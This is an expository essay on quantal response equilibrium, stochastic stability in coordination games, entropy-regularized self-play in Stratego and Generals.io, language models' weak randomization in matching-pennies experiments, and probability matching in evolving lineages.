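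QRE predicts the direction of the effect correctly but has trouble matching its size. With softmax responses and the same temperature for both players, the equilibrium for this game never puts more than about 85% probability on the row with the big prize, at any temperature. Researchers who fitted QRE to similar experiments had the same difficulty. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, report that one group, which included McKelvey and Palfrey, had to give each player a separate temperature. Another group, which included Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, fitted its data only after adding a parameter for risk aversion.

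The traveller's dilemma is a more extreme case. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value. It pays both owners the lower of the two claims, then adds a reward R for whoever claimed less and deducts R from whoever claimed more. For any R above one cent, each traveller gains by claiming a cent less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. In an experiment that Monica Capra, Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Holt published in 1999, claims could range from 80 to 200 cents and R from 5 to 80 cents. Average claims ended up close to the maximum of 200 when R was 5 or 10 cents, but close to 80, as Nash equilibrium predicts, when R was 50 or 80 cents.

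Errors explain why the size of R matters. Suppose the other traveller claims any amount between 80 and 200 with equal probability. The best claim is then 200 − 2R, or the minimum if that is higher. This is 190 cents when R is 5, 100 when R is 50, and 80 when R is 80. Travellers in a QRE choose less erratically than this, but R affects their claims in the same way. When R is small, claiming too high costs a traveller little, and each traveller's high claims give the other more reason to claim high. When R is large, mistakes cost more, and play moves close to the Nash equilibrium. Haile and colleagues count the traveller's dilemma among the games in which researchers have shown that QRE matches behaviour.

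### Could any behaviour refute it?

Haile and colleagues then ask how much such a match proves. They use the general form of QRE, which applies the random-utility model to games by adding a random shock to each action's expected payoff. They prove that for any finite game and any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some set of mean-zero shocks makes those probabilities a QRE. This holds even if the modeller requires either that the shocks to different actions be independent or that they all have the same distribution. QRE rules out some choice probabilities only when the modeller imposes both conditions or adds others.

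The matching-pennies game above shows how the trick works. Suppose Row plays Up only 10% of the time although Column plays Left 90% of the time. Up is then worth 3.6 and Down 0.1, so Row nearly always takes the action that is worth 3.5 less. The following shocks rationalize this behaviour. Up's shock is drawn evenly from the range −18 to 18. Down's shock is the same number plus 3.6, minus 36 if the result exceeds 18. Taken separately, both shocks are spread evenly over the same range and have mean zero. But nine times in ten Down's shock is 3.6 higher than Up's, which is slightly more than the 3.5 difference in payoffs, so Row plays Down. One time in ten it is 32.4 lower, and Row plays Up, so the model reproduces Row's choice frequencies exactly.

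Haile and colleagues conclude that the tests depend on the added assumptions, not that QRE is wrong. Softmax with a single temperature is a strong assumption. In the worked game, its equilibria form a single curve from Up 0.50 and Left 0.50 at very high temperatures to the Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls, and any data far from that curve count against it. In a symmetric game with two actions each, however, the curve may rule out almost no data. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend testing QRE across related games, with restrictions on how the shocks may change from one game to the next.

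Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied with regular QRE, which restricts players' responses directly and leaves out the shocks. Every action must have some chance of being played, probabilities must vary continuously with payoffs, raising an action's payoff must raise its probability, and a better action must be likelier than a worse one. The last condition rules out most pairs of probabilities in the worked game. If Row played Up less than half the time, Left would be Column's better action, and Column would take it more than half the time. But Up is Row's better action whenever Left is likelier than 20%, so Row would have to play Up more than half the time, a contradiction. The same reasoning confines Left to between 20% and 50%. Regular QRE therefore allows only 15% of all possible pairs of probabilities and excludes Row's absurd behaviour. It allows the 96% that Goeree and Holt observed, provided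 the two players can differ in how noisy they are.

Quantal response equilibrium still assumes that everyone has correct beliefs. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, quote a behavioural economist who liked "the Q and the R but not the E". They find it odd to suppose that players who make mistakes can solve equations that even mathematicians can only approximate. Their alternative, M equilibrium, requires only that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and that their beliefs rank those actions in the same order as their opponents' actual behaviour does. In the paper's example game, Row may believe that Column plays Left 90% of the time when the true figure is 39%, because Up is better for Row either way.

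Goeree and Louis tested this with five versions of asymmetric matching pennies. Nash equilibrium, several kinds of QRE and models of limited reasoning all predict the same play in every version, but the subjects' choices differed substantially. Their stated beliefs also differed between versions, varied from person to person and did not match what their opponents did. This is stronger evidence against QRE than a poor fit in one game, because those kinds of QRE predict the same play in all five versions at any temperature.

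M equilibrium's tolerance makes its predictions less precise. It predicts a region instead of a point, and that region contains every regular QRE. *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that the region can be unrealistically large even in simple games. According to Goeree and Louis, the region shrinks quickly as players and actions are added, so the objection is strongest for small games like those in their first experiment.

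### Language models as players

Foster tested six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Gemma 4, on the same laboratory game, asymmetric matching pennies. When the game had the eightfold prize and the models reasoned before answering, those playing Row chose the row with that prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like the human subjects.

There was little noise in this behaviour, although an analyst might take it for a QRE at a low temperature. Foster wrote several versions of the prompt, varying the order of the actions and the letters that labelled them, and gave each version to Gemma 4 forty times. With the fourfold and eightfold prizes, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all forty times in 65 of 72 versions of Row's prompt. When the game was symmetric, so that neither action was better against an even mix, all six models almost always picked whichever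 action came first in the prompt. Each action came first in half the prompts, so the totals came out at 50%, which on their own would suggest that the models chose at random.

Reasoning did not make the models' choices random enough. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies, and in every one the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. Even when Foster removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, the reasoning models nearly always chose the likelier letter.

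In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted QRE directly to language models, re-examining their earlier results from seven models. In one of their games, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and sets a level at which it will challenge the opponent's claim. In the equilibrium they calculated, players with a 3 or lower bluff two thirds of the time. The models' bluff rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A fixed bluff rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as every version of QRE that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried.

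Their audit also shows that a fitted temperature can badly mislead. In the first release, a limit on answer length left some replies empty, and the software silently replaced them with fixed moves. Rewording the prompt raised the bluff rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. The fitted temperature also depends on the units of payoff and on the model's sampling temperature. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat it as a summary of the data rather than a measure of how rational a model is.

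Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, suspect that QRE fails because it makes the players' choices independent. They start from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Their version allows a limited gain from disobeying each recommendation and selects the joint distribution with the highest entropy within those limits. They compared it with softmax QRE on human play in twelve two-by-two games and on 201,600 decisions by six deployments of GPT-5 models. Their version fitted the human data much better and the games between AI models better overall. Softmax QRE did better on games between humans and AI, but they had calculated the joint frequencies for those games by multiplying the two sides' separate frequencies, so the data contained no correlation.

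Haile and colleagues' objection also applies here. In a two-by-two game, the new concept has four adjustable limits, one for each action of each player, but the joint distribution has only three free probabilities. With that much freedom, a close fit to one game is weak evidence for the concept. Using limits fitted to old games to predict play in new ones would be a harder test.

### Why self-play goes in circles

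Game-playing AI uses the same equations for a different purpose. In self-play, a program plays against itself and shifts probability towards moves that led to wins. When players move simultaneously or hide information, good strategies often have to be random, and players using simple learning rules tend to keep adjusting to each other without settling.

The symmetric version of matching pennies shows why. One player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other player gets the opposite. Let x and y be the matcher's and the other player's probabilities of heads, each minus one half. The matcher's average payoff is 4xy. If each player follows the gradient of its own payoff, x changes in proportion to 4y and y in proportion to −4x, so the pair always moves at right angles to the line that joins it to the equilibrium, which takes it round in a circle. With steps of finite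 size η, the pair spirals outward, because each step runs along the tangent and ends slightly further out. The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² per step. At η = 0.05 the distance grows by 2% a step, and players who start 0.1 away reach the edge, where one of them has stopped randomizing, after roughly 80 steps.

Now give both players an entropy bonus with weight α. Near one half it pulls x and y back with strength 4α, and the factor for the squared distance becomes

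(1 − 4ηα)² + 16η².

With α = 0.2 and the same step size, this is 0.96, so the distance now shrinks by 2% a step. The distance shrinks only if the step size η is below α/(2 + 2α²), so weak regularization requires small steps.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, made this into a general method, magnetic mirror descent. At each step a player with current policy π, whose actions have values Q against the opponent's current policy, picks the new policy π′ that maximizes

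expected value − α D(π′‖r) − (1/η) D(π′‖π).

The first penalty keeps the policy near a reference r, which they call the magnet, and the second keeps each step short. The solution is

π′(a) ∝ [π(a) r(a)^(αη) exp(ηQ(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

With α = 0, this is the selection rule for discrete rounds. When α > 0, the outer exponent discounts the past a little at every step, like the fading memory in Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield's model. Setting π′ = π shows that the process can stop at r(a) exp(Q(a)/α), rescaled to sum to 1, which is the softmax with a KL penalty. When both players have stopped and the reference is uniform, they are in a QRE.

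Sokota and colleagues prove that the players converge to the QRE in two-player zero-sum games. Provided η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute size, their divergence from the QRE shrinks by at least a factor of 1 + ηα per step. In matching pennies with α = 0.2 and η = 0.2, this guarantees that the divergence halves about every 18 steps. At α = 0.02, with the largest step the theorem allows, halving takes about 1,700 steps. Lowering the temperature therefore brings the QRE closer to the Nash equilibrium, from which it generally differs, but slows convergence. Two practical remedies are to start with a high temperature and lower it during training, or to let the reference follow the policy. In small poker and board games, both variants came at least about as close to the Nash equilibrium as counterfactual regret minimization, a leading specialized method, though an improved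 version of that method still beat them.

### From DeepNash to Generals.io

DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego, moves the reference in stages. Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent, so a player who always puts the flag in the same corner soon loses it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method on matching pennies, with a temperature of 0.2 and a reference that plays heads 99.9% of the time for both players. The replicator equation, which would otherwise cycle, settles with the matcher playing heads 90% of the time and the opponent 26%. These probabilities become the new reference, and the process repeats. Solving for the next two resting points gives about 47% for the matcher and 39% for the opponent, then 48% and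 50%.

The full-sized version won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online Stratego platform. The randomness of the softmax rule had steadied its learning but was partly a handicap during play, because the rule gives every legal move some probability, even a blunder. Perolat and colleagues had to remove very unlikely moves, first in a late phase of training and then again during play.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that DeepNash's online opponents were well below the top level and did not know they were facing a program. Their program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt and had three weeks to look for a weakness. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated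 $3 million or more for DeepNash.

Ataraxos regularizes the network that arranges the pieces with an entropy bonus, and the network that moves them with a KL penalty for deviating from a reference policy that picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Both start strong and weaken on a schedule. Sokota and colleagues compare the regularization to a reserve of energy. Reducing it too cautiously left the program weaker than it could have been. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly, but then its entropy collapsed, it had little capacity left to learn, and it was often easy to exploit.

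Before each move, Ataraxos searches ahead and takes one more step of magnetic mirror descent from its trained policy. This search raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty for departing from the trained policy, the search lowered the rating to 1733 because it tuned moves to quirks of the simulated opponent, which was Ataraxos itself.

Generals.io is a faster game, in which players move armies across a grid every half second and see only their own territory and its immediate surroundings. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent entirely against its current self and rewarded it only for winning. They used a plain entropy bonus to stop the agent from settling too early on narrow strategies. They also tried replacing the bonus with a pull towards several hand-designed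 policies, saw no improvement, and went back to plain entropy because it was simpler. A KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy would have turned their method into magnetic mirror descent, but training was stable without it, and their learning algorithm already limits the size of each update.

The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the public ladder. It won 82% of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. A version that used a running average of the agent's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations was stronger than the latest version, by an average of 65 Elo points from the 4,000th iteration on. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged version keeps some skill against styles of play that the latest version no longer meets.

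Straka and colleagues disagree with Sokota and colleagues about how carefully the temperature has to fall. They tried three pairs of schedules for the bonus and the learning rate, and all three produced agents of similar strength. They suspect that the range of a schedule matters more than its exact shape. But they ran each pair only once, and in a different game, so we can't yet say that the careful schedules in Stratego were unnecessary.

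### What an opponent can use

Competition in these games removes predictable players if their opponents learn. In the worked game at α = 1, Row plays Up 72% of the time. A Column that notices this and always plays Right earns 0.72, more than its Nash payoff of 0.50, and Row's payoff falls from 1.30 to 0.28. But if Column doesn't learn and keeps playing Left 39% of the time, the most profitable player in Row's role is one that always plays Up. Selection then removes all of Row's noise, as it does for a chooser who faces only nature.

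A player therefore needs the right mix of actions, not just randomness. In a zero-sum game, a player who uses the Nash mix is guaranteed at least the value of the game on average, even if the opponent knows the mix. A player with a different mix, including one that is too random, has no such guarantee. DeepNash's occasional blunders were highly random but still mistakes. A high temperature early in training is useful because it keeps the learner from nearly abandoning some actions before it has found the right mix, but the temperature has to be much lower by the time the player meets a strong opponent.

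Language models fail in the other direction. In Foster's game, if Column knows that Row will always choose the row with the big prize, Column earns a third more than in equilibrium. Foster then offered the models a tool that returns random numbers. When asked only to choose with a stated probability, all six models used the tool almost every time and came close to the target. In the game, Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric but in only 7% when one of its prizes was four or eight times the base. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a sample of replies could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no reliable gain against Haiku and Luna, which used the tool regularly.

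Showing the models their own past choices, without the tool, improved their overall proportions but made their next move easier to predict. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models came within five percentage points of the target, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who saw the last choice could usually have predicted the next one. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from a fair coin. Foster adds that if many users delegate their decisions to the same model, what an opponent learns by playing one copy may help it against the others.

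## Conventions that shift when people err

Asymmetric matching pennies has a single Nash equilibrium, so errors can only move the players around near it. Many other games have several equilibria. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and nobody gains by deviating alone. The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one convention over the other. In such games, small, persistent errors can determine which convention prevails, and sometimes it is the one that gives everyone a lower payoff.

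The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters who hunt stag together get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Stag–stag and hare–hare are both Nash equilibria.

### Two hunters who keep revising

Suppose at each step one of the two hunters, picked at random, looks at what the other is doing and chooses again by the softmax rule. Hunting stag is better by 1 if the other is hunting stag, and hunting hare is better by 3 if the other is hunting hare.

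Let the function Φ equal 1 when both hunters choose stag, 3 when both choose hare, and 0 when their choices differ. Whenever one hunter switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that hunter's payoff. Game theorists call such a function a potential, and a game that has one an exact potential game.

The potential determines how often the pair is in each state. Take two states s and s′ that differ only in what one hunter does. A move in either direction requires chance to pick that hunter, and the softmax denominator is the same both ways because the other hunter's action is the same. The ratio of the two transition probabilities is therefore

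P(s→s′) / P(s′→s) = exp([Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]/α).

If each state has a probability proportional to exp(Φ/α), the flow from s to s′ equals the flow back, so the probabilities don't change. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the pair can reach any state from any other, and its long-run behaviour approaches this distribution wherever it starts. At α = 1, the weights are 20.1 for hare–hare, 2.7 for stag–stag and 1 for each of the two mismatches.

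| Temperature α | Hare–hare | Stag–stag | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| 1 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.5% |

At α = 1 each hunter's payoff averages 2.99, about a quarter less than the 4 each would get if both always hunted stag. Mismatches account for 0.20 of the shortfall, and the other 0.81 comes from the time both spend hunting hare.

### Risk dominance

A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag with probability p gets an average of 4p from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 75%. That makes hare–hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if a player loses more by deviating alone from it than by deviating alone from the other equilibrium. Here, a player loses 3 by deviating from hare–hare and 1 by deviating from stag–stag. Equivalently,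 hare is the better reply to someone who chooses between stag and hare by flipping a coin. Stag–stag is payoff-dominant, meaning both players get more from it than from hare–hare.

Under the softmax rule, a hunter's choice depends on the differences in payoff between their own options, not on how high the payoffs in a convention are. Suppose each hunter gets a bonus of 10 whenever the other hunts stag. The stag convention now gives each hunter 14, and the hare convention still gives 3. But a hunter's own choice doesn't affect whether they get the bonus, so the potential is unchanged and the pair still spends 81% of its time at hare–hare.

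Errors can favour the better convention. In *Learning*, Yildiz uses a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In this game, A is both the better convention and the risk-dominant one.

### Counting errors and weighing them

Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not approach zero as the noise approaches zero. In the two-person stag hunt, only hare–hare is stochastically stable, because it is exp(2/α) times as likely as stag–stag and that ratio grows without limit as α approaches zero.

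*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied this idea to whole populations, as did a separate paper by Young the same year. Players in these models normally choose the best response to the population's current behavior, but with a small fixed probability ε they do something else. A population at either convention would stay there for good without these errors, but with them it eventually leaves, so the long-run prediction depends on which convention is harder to leave.

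Suppose ten hunters revise their choices one at a time, each responding to the share of the group that hunts stag. Stag is the best response if at least eight of the ten hunt it. From all-stag, three errors reduce the number to seven, which makes hare everyone's best response, and the group then moves to all-hare with no further errors. Moving from all-hare to all-stag takes eight errors. The chance of leaving all-stag is of the order of ε³ and the chance of leaving all-hare is of the order of ε⁸, so when ε is small the group spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

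Some softmax errors are likelier than others, so they have to be weighted. In *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, Sandholm compares the two rules by giving each error a weight that measures how fast its probability vanishes as the noise does. Every error has the same weight under the fixed-probability rule, while under softmax the weight is the payoff the error gives up. The first hunter to leave the all-stag group gives up 1, the second 0.6 and the third 0.2, for a total of 1.8. Leaving all-hare takes eight errors, with weights falling from 3 for the first hunter and 2.6 for the second to 0.2 for the eighth, for a total of 12.8. The stag convention is easier to leave under both rules, because leaving it takes fewer errors and their total softmax weight is lower.

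### If error rates differ between conventions

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) challenged the assumption that ε is the same in every state. If errors are experiments, as many theorists interpreted them, then people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while people stuck in the worse convention might well try something new.

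Their example is a milder stag hunt. Two players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. In a mismatch, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. The first action is the best response if more than 60% of a large population uses it. Leaving the better convention therefore takes errors by 40% of the population, and leaving the worse one takes errors by 60%, so with equal error rates the worse convention wins. If the error rate is instead ε where the second action is the best response and εᵃ where the first one is, the chance of leaving the better convention is roughly ε to the power 0.4aN, and the chance of leaving the worse one is roughly ε to the power 0.6N, where N is the population size. The better convention then wins if a exceeds 1.5. For example, if people err once in a hundred tries in the worse convention, they must err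 less than once in a thousand tries in the better one. In the original stag hunt, a must exceed 3, which means less than one error in a million tries.

Bergin and Lipman then prove that, for any game and any form of error, suitably chosen small error rates can bring the long-run distribution as close as one likes to any distribution that was possible without errors. A theorist can thus obtain any strict equilibrium, or any mixture of them. The error rates must shrink at different speeds in different states, however. In the models of Young and of Mailath and colleagues, making errors a thousand times rarer in one state than in another changes nothing in the limit, as long as that ratio stays fixed. Bergin and Lipman conclude that any prediction must come from a theory of why people err.

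In one such theory, from *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2002), players choose their own error rates by weighing the payoff they would lose against the effort of avoiding mistakes. Errors are then rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the original prediction returns. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the effort matters less than the players' attention to payoff losses when they choose their error rates.

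The disagreement is therefore about which payoff people respond to. In the 8/6 game, a lone deviator loses 4 in the better convention and 6 in the worse one. If people err less when they have more to lose, they err less in the worse convention, which is the opposite of what Bergin and Lipman suggested. The traveller's dilemma supports this sensitivity to losses, since claims moved close to the Nash equilibrium once mistakes lost players more. But those players made mistakes or misjudgements while trying to earn more in the game at hand. A hunter who keeps going after stag alone in the hope that others will follow accepts the loss on purpose, and a theory based on the size of the loss is little help in predicting how often that happens. Experience may also matter. Bergin and Lipman cite a model by the economist Lawrence Blume in which error rates fall quickly in states that the population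 has visited often. Many long-run outcomes are possible in that model too, because a convention that happens to be common early on becomes hard to leave.

### When the potential stops predicting

The calculation for the two hunters assumed that the game had an exact potential and that the hunters took turns. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, studied softmax revision without either restriction. They found that it still leads to Nash equilibria in the broader class of best-response potential games, where a common function only has to give the same best replies as the players' payoffs. But outside exact potential games, it can fail to select the state with the highest potential.

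In a small example, two players can coordinate on A, which gives the first player 1 and the second 10, or on B, which gives them 3 and 2. A mismatch gives both nothing. The game has no exact potential, but it has a weighted one, a function whose changes match each player's payoff changes after rescaling by a constant for that player. This function is highest at A, which is also risk-dominant by the usual test for asymmetric games, the product of the two players' losses from deviating (10 at A, 6 at B). Yet softmax revision selects B. At A, the first player loses only 1 by erring, and the second player's best reply is then to follow. At B, the smallest loss from an error is 2. The second player's large stake in A doesn't prevent the move to B, because an error by the first player alone is enough to start it.

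Timing matters even in the stag hunt. If both hunters revise at every step, each responding to the other's last choice, then at α = 1 they spend 72% of the time at hare–hare, 2% at stag–stag and 25% mismatched. Each hunts stag 15% of the time, exactly as often as when they take turns, but they coordinate much less. As the temperature falls, they still settle on hare–hare.

### Learners who forget

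In the models so far, a player responds to what others are doing now. The learners of Sato and colleagues respond to their memory of past rewards. Each action i has a score Qᵢ that grows with its average reward Rᵢ and fades at a rate m:

dQᵢ/dt = Rᵢ − mQᵢ.

The learner picks action i with a probability xᵢ proportional to exp(bQᵢ), where b is the rate of adaptation. Differentiating this softmax gives

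dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ b (dQᵢ/dt − the average of dQ/dt over actions).

Since bQᵢ equals ln xᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action, the scores drop out when the first equation goes into the second:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [b(Rᵢ − R̄) + m(−ln xᵢ − H)].

The first term in the brackets is the replicator equation, where R̄ is the average reward. The second term is the boost that forgetting gives to rare actions, for which −ln xᵢ is large. H is the entropy of the learner's choices.

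In a game, Rᵢ depends on what the other players are doing. At a rest point where every action has some probability, the brackets must be zero for all actions at once. That requires bRᵢ − m ln xᵢ to be the same for each action, or

xᵢ ∝ exp(Rᵢ b/m).

Every player is then making a softmax reply, at temperature m/b, to the other players' actual probabilities. The rest points are therefore quantal response equilibria. (Learners don't always reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, Sato and colleagues found that two learners with perfect memory could move chaotically, and that forgetting produced cycles as well as chaos.)

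In the stag hunt, at temperatures above about 0.28, the only quantal response equilibrium has both players mostly hunting hare. At 0.25 there are three equilibria, with stag probabilities of 97%, 87% and nearly zero. Two identical learners who start above 87% settle at 97% and stay there, but hunters who take turns choosing at the same temperature spend 99.97% of their time both hunting hare. The results differ because the learning equation averages over many plays before each small adjustment, which removes the runs of errors that would move a pair from one convention to the other.

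Noise in the payoffs does not restore those escapes. *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2010) analyzes learners with perfect memory whose payoffs fluctuate at random. However strong the fluctuations, strategies that are always worse than some alternative die out, and learners who start close enough to a strict equilibrium very probably converge to it. Both stag–stag and hare–hare are strict equilibria, so either can last. For conventions to shift, the randomness must be in people's choices, and its rate must not fade as they learn.

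### Hunters who like a gamble

In September 2026, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, showed that attitudes to risk can reverse the selection of the safer convention. Their agents value a random payoff R at

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where E is the expected value. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative β to bad ones, while β = 0 gives the ordinary average. The agents then revise by either of the two rules, fixed-probability errors or softmax.

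In a large population playing the stag hunt, β changes how many others must hunt stag before it becomes attractive. Hare is worth 3 at any β because it carries no risk. Stag becomes the better choice when its share exceeds

(exp(3β) − 1) / (exp(4β) − 1).

The threshold is 97% at β = −1, 75% for β close to 0, and 36% at β = 1. When agents err with a fixed probability, the stag convention wins once the threshold falls below 50%, at β = 0.61. Under softmax, the crossover is at β = 0.90. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-action game has such a crossover if one convention pays more and the other has the better worst case. If one convention has both advantages, it wins at every β.

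Someone with a β of 0.61 has a strong taste for risk and would give up a sure 3 for a coin flip between 4 and nothing, which is worth 2 on average. Ordinary differences in temperament seem unlikely to save the stag convention here, although a designer of artificial learners could set β that high.

Mohammadi and colleagues also simulated two populations of 100 agents with opposed preferences between two conventions. Each run started with both populations split evenly between the conventions and lasted 1,500 revisions. As the first population became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the convention it preferred, and the change came near the value of β that the theory predicts. But agents erred in only about one in 22,000 revisions, so about one run in fifteen contained any error at all. The simulations therefore show which convention an evenly split population moves to, but they contain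 almost none of the escapes from an established convention that the theorem describes.

### How long the change takes

A group can take an extremely long time to leave a convention. Suppose all ten hunters start out hunting stag, the error rate is 1%, and one hunter, picked at random, revises at each step. On average, it takes about 31,000 revisions before seven or fewer are hunting stag. With thirty hunters, it takes eight errors to reach the tipping point, and the average wait is about 8.4 billion revisions. If every hunter reconsiders once a day, that is nine years for the group of ten and about 760,000 years for the group of thirty. Stochastic stability correctly predicts the long-run convention in both cases, but for the larger group the starting convention is a far better prediction.

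Lower noise concentrates long-run play more heavily on one convention, but it also makes that convention slower to take over. Two hunters who take turns revising their choices at α = 0.5 go from stag–stag to hare–hare in 18 revisions on average. At α = 0.1, the long-run share of stag–stag is about two in a billion, but a pair that starts there needs about 44,000 revisions on average to leave. An observer can predict such a pair's next choice almost perfectly, and also the convention it will eventually adopt, but not when the change will come. A stag convention that has already lasted 40,000 revisions has practically the same expected time left as a new one.

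Waits are much shorter when people respond only to their neighbours. If the thirty hunters stand in a ring and each responds only to the two beside them, a single hare hunter gives both neighbours a reason to switch, because with one neighbour hunting hare, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3. After one error in an all-stag ring, the hunter who erred will return to stag if picked to revise before either neighbour. If a neighbour is picked first, which happens two times in three, there are two hare hunters side by side, each with a reason to keep hunting hare, and hare spreads outwards from them. At the same 1% error rate, the whole ring switches to hare in about three weeks or less on average. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, found that with such local interaction, players who always choose the best response can end up coordinating on the risk-dominant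 action merely because they revise in random order.

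## A lineage facing a shared gamble

A hunter who makes a mistake bears the loss, even when the mistake moves the group to a better convention. In a lineage, which is a population of copies that inherit the same choice probabilities, random choice can raise the long-run growth rate. A lineage whose members always make the better bet can die out.

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, show this with a simple model. Each individual lives for one generation, chooses once between two actions, a and b, and reproduces asexually. Its offspring inherit f, the probability of choosing a. Suppose that in each generation, independently of the others, conditions favour a with probability 80% and b with probability 20%. Individuals that chose the favoured action have m offspring each, and the rest have none. Conditions are the same for every member of the lineage, so they all share the risk.

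### Why matching wins

In a large lineage, almost exactly a share f of the members choose a. The lineage therefore multiplies by mf in generations that favour a and by m(1 − f) in the others. Its long-run growth rate, the expected logarithm of that factor, is

ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this expression, 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), is positive below f = 0.8 and negative above it, so the fastest-growing lineage chooses *a* 80% of the time. Its choice probabilities equal the probabilities of the conditions, which psychologists call probability matching. People often do this when they guess the tosses of a biased coin, and researchers have also reported it in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

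A matching individual picks the right action with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while one that always chooses a is right with probability 0.8. But if every member of a lineage always chooses a, they all fail in the first generation that favours b. Such a lineage has an 11% chance of lasting ten generations and about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty.

A lineage that always chooses the likelier action can be the largest until conditions favour the other one. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated a case in which conditions favoured one action 75% of the time, a right choice produced three offspring and each lineage began with ten members. After 13 generations, the lineage that always chose the likelier action had 15.9 million members, while the matching lineage, which chose it 75% of the time, had 31,149. In the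 next generation conditions favoured the other action, and the larger lineage died out. By generation 25 the matching lineage had 174 million members, compared with 7.2 million for a lineage that chose the likelier action 90% of the time.

Brennan and Lo describe matching as a primitive kind of altruism, because the individual does worse so that the population can survive. Whether the individual does worse depends on how its offspring are counted, and neither choice is a sacrifice when they are counted as a share of the next generation. In the 80/20 example, an individual that chooses b in a matching lineage succeeds only one time in five, but when it does, only a fifth of the others succeed with it. Its expected number of offspring, relative to the average in the same generation, is 0.2 × (1/0.2) = 1. For an individual that chooses a, it is 0.8 × (1/0.8), which is also 1.

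### The cost of a wrong mix

Write p for the true probabilities, 80% and 20%, and let f stand for the lineage's mix of choices. The growth rate then splits into three parts:

ln m − H(p) − D(p‖f).

The first part, ln m, is the growth of a lineage that is always right. The entropy H(p), here 0.500 nats, is the growth that any lineage loses if it cannot foresee the conditions. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) derives the same penalty for evolving populations in general. The last part, the KL divergence between the conditions and the lineage's choices, is zero only if the lineage's choice probabilities match the probabilities of the conditions.

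| Chooses a | Individual succeeds | Growth lost to the wrong mix (nats) | Growth factor if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.193 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.044 | 1.74 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.429 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 0 at the first bad generation |

A loss of 0.044 nats per generation adds up, so after 100 generations a matching lineage typically outnumbers its 90% rival by 85 to 1. Too little randomness can also do more harm than too much. With three offspring per success, a lineage that picks b less than about four times in a thousand shrinks in the long run, while one that flips a fair coin grows by half every generation.

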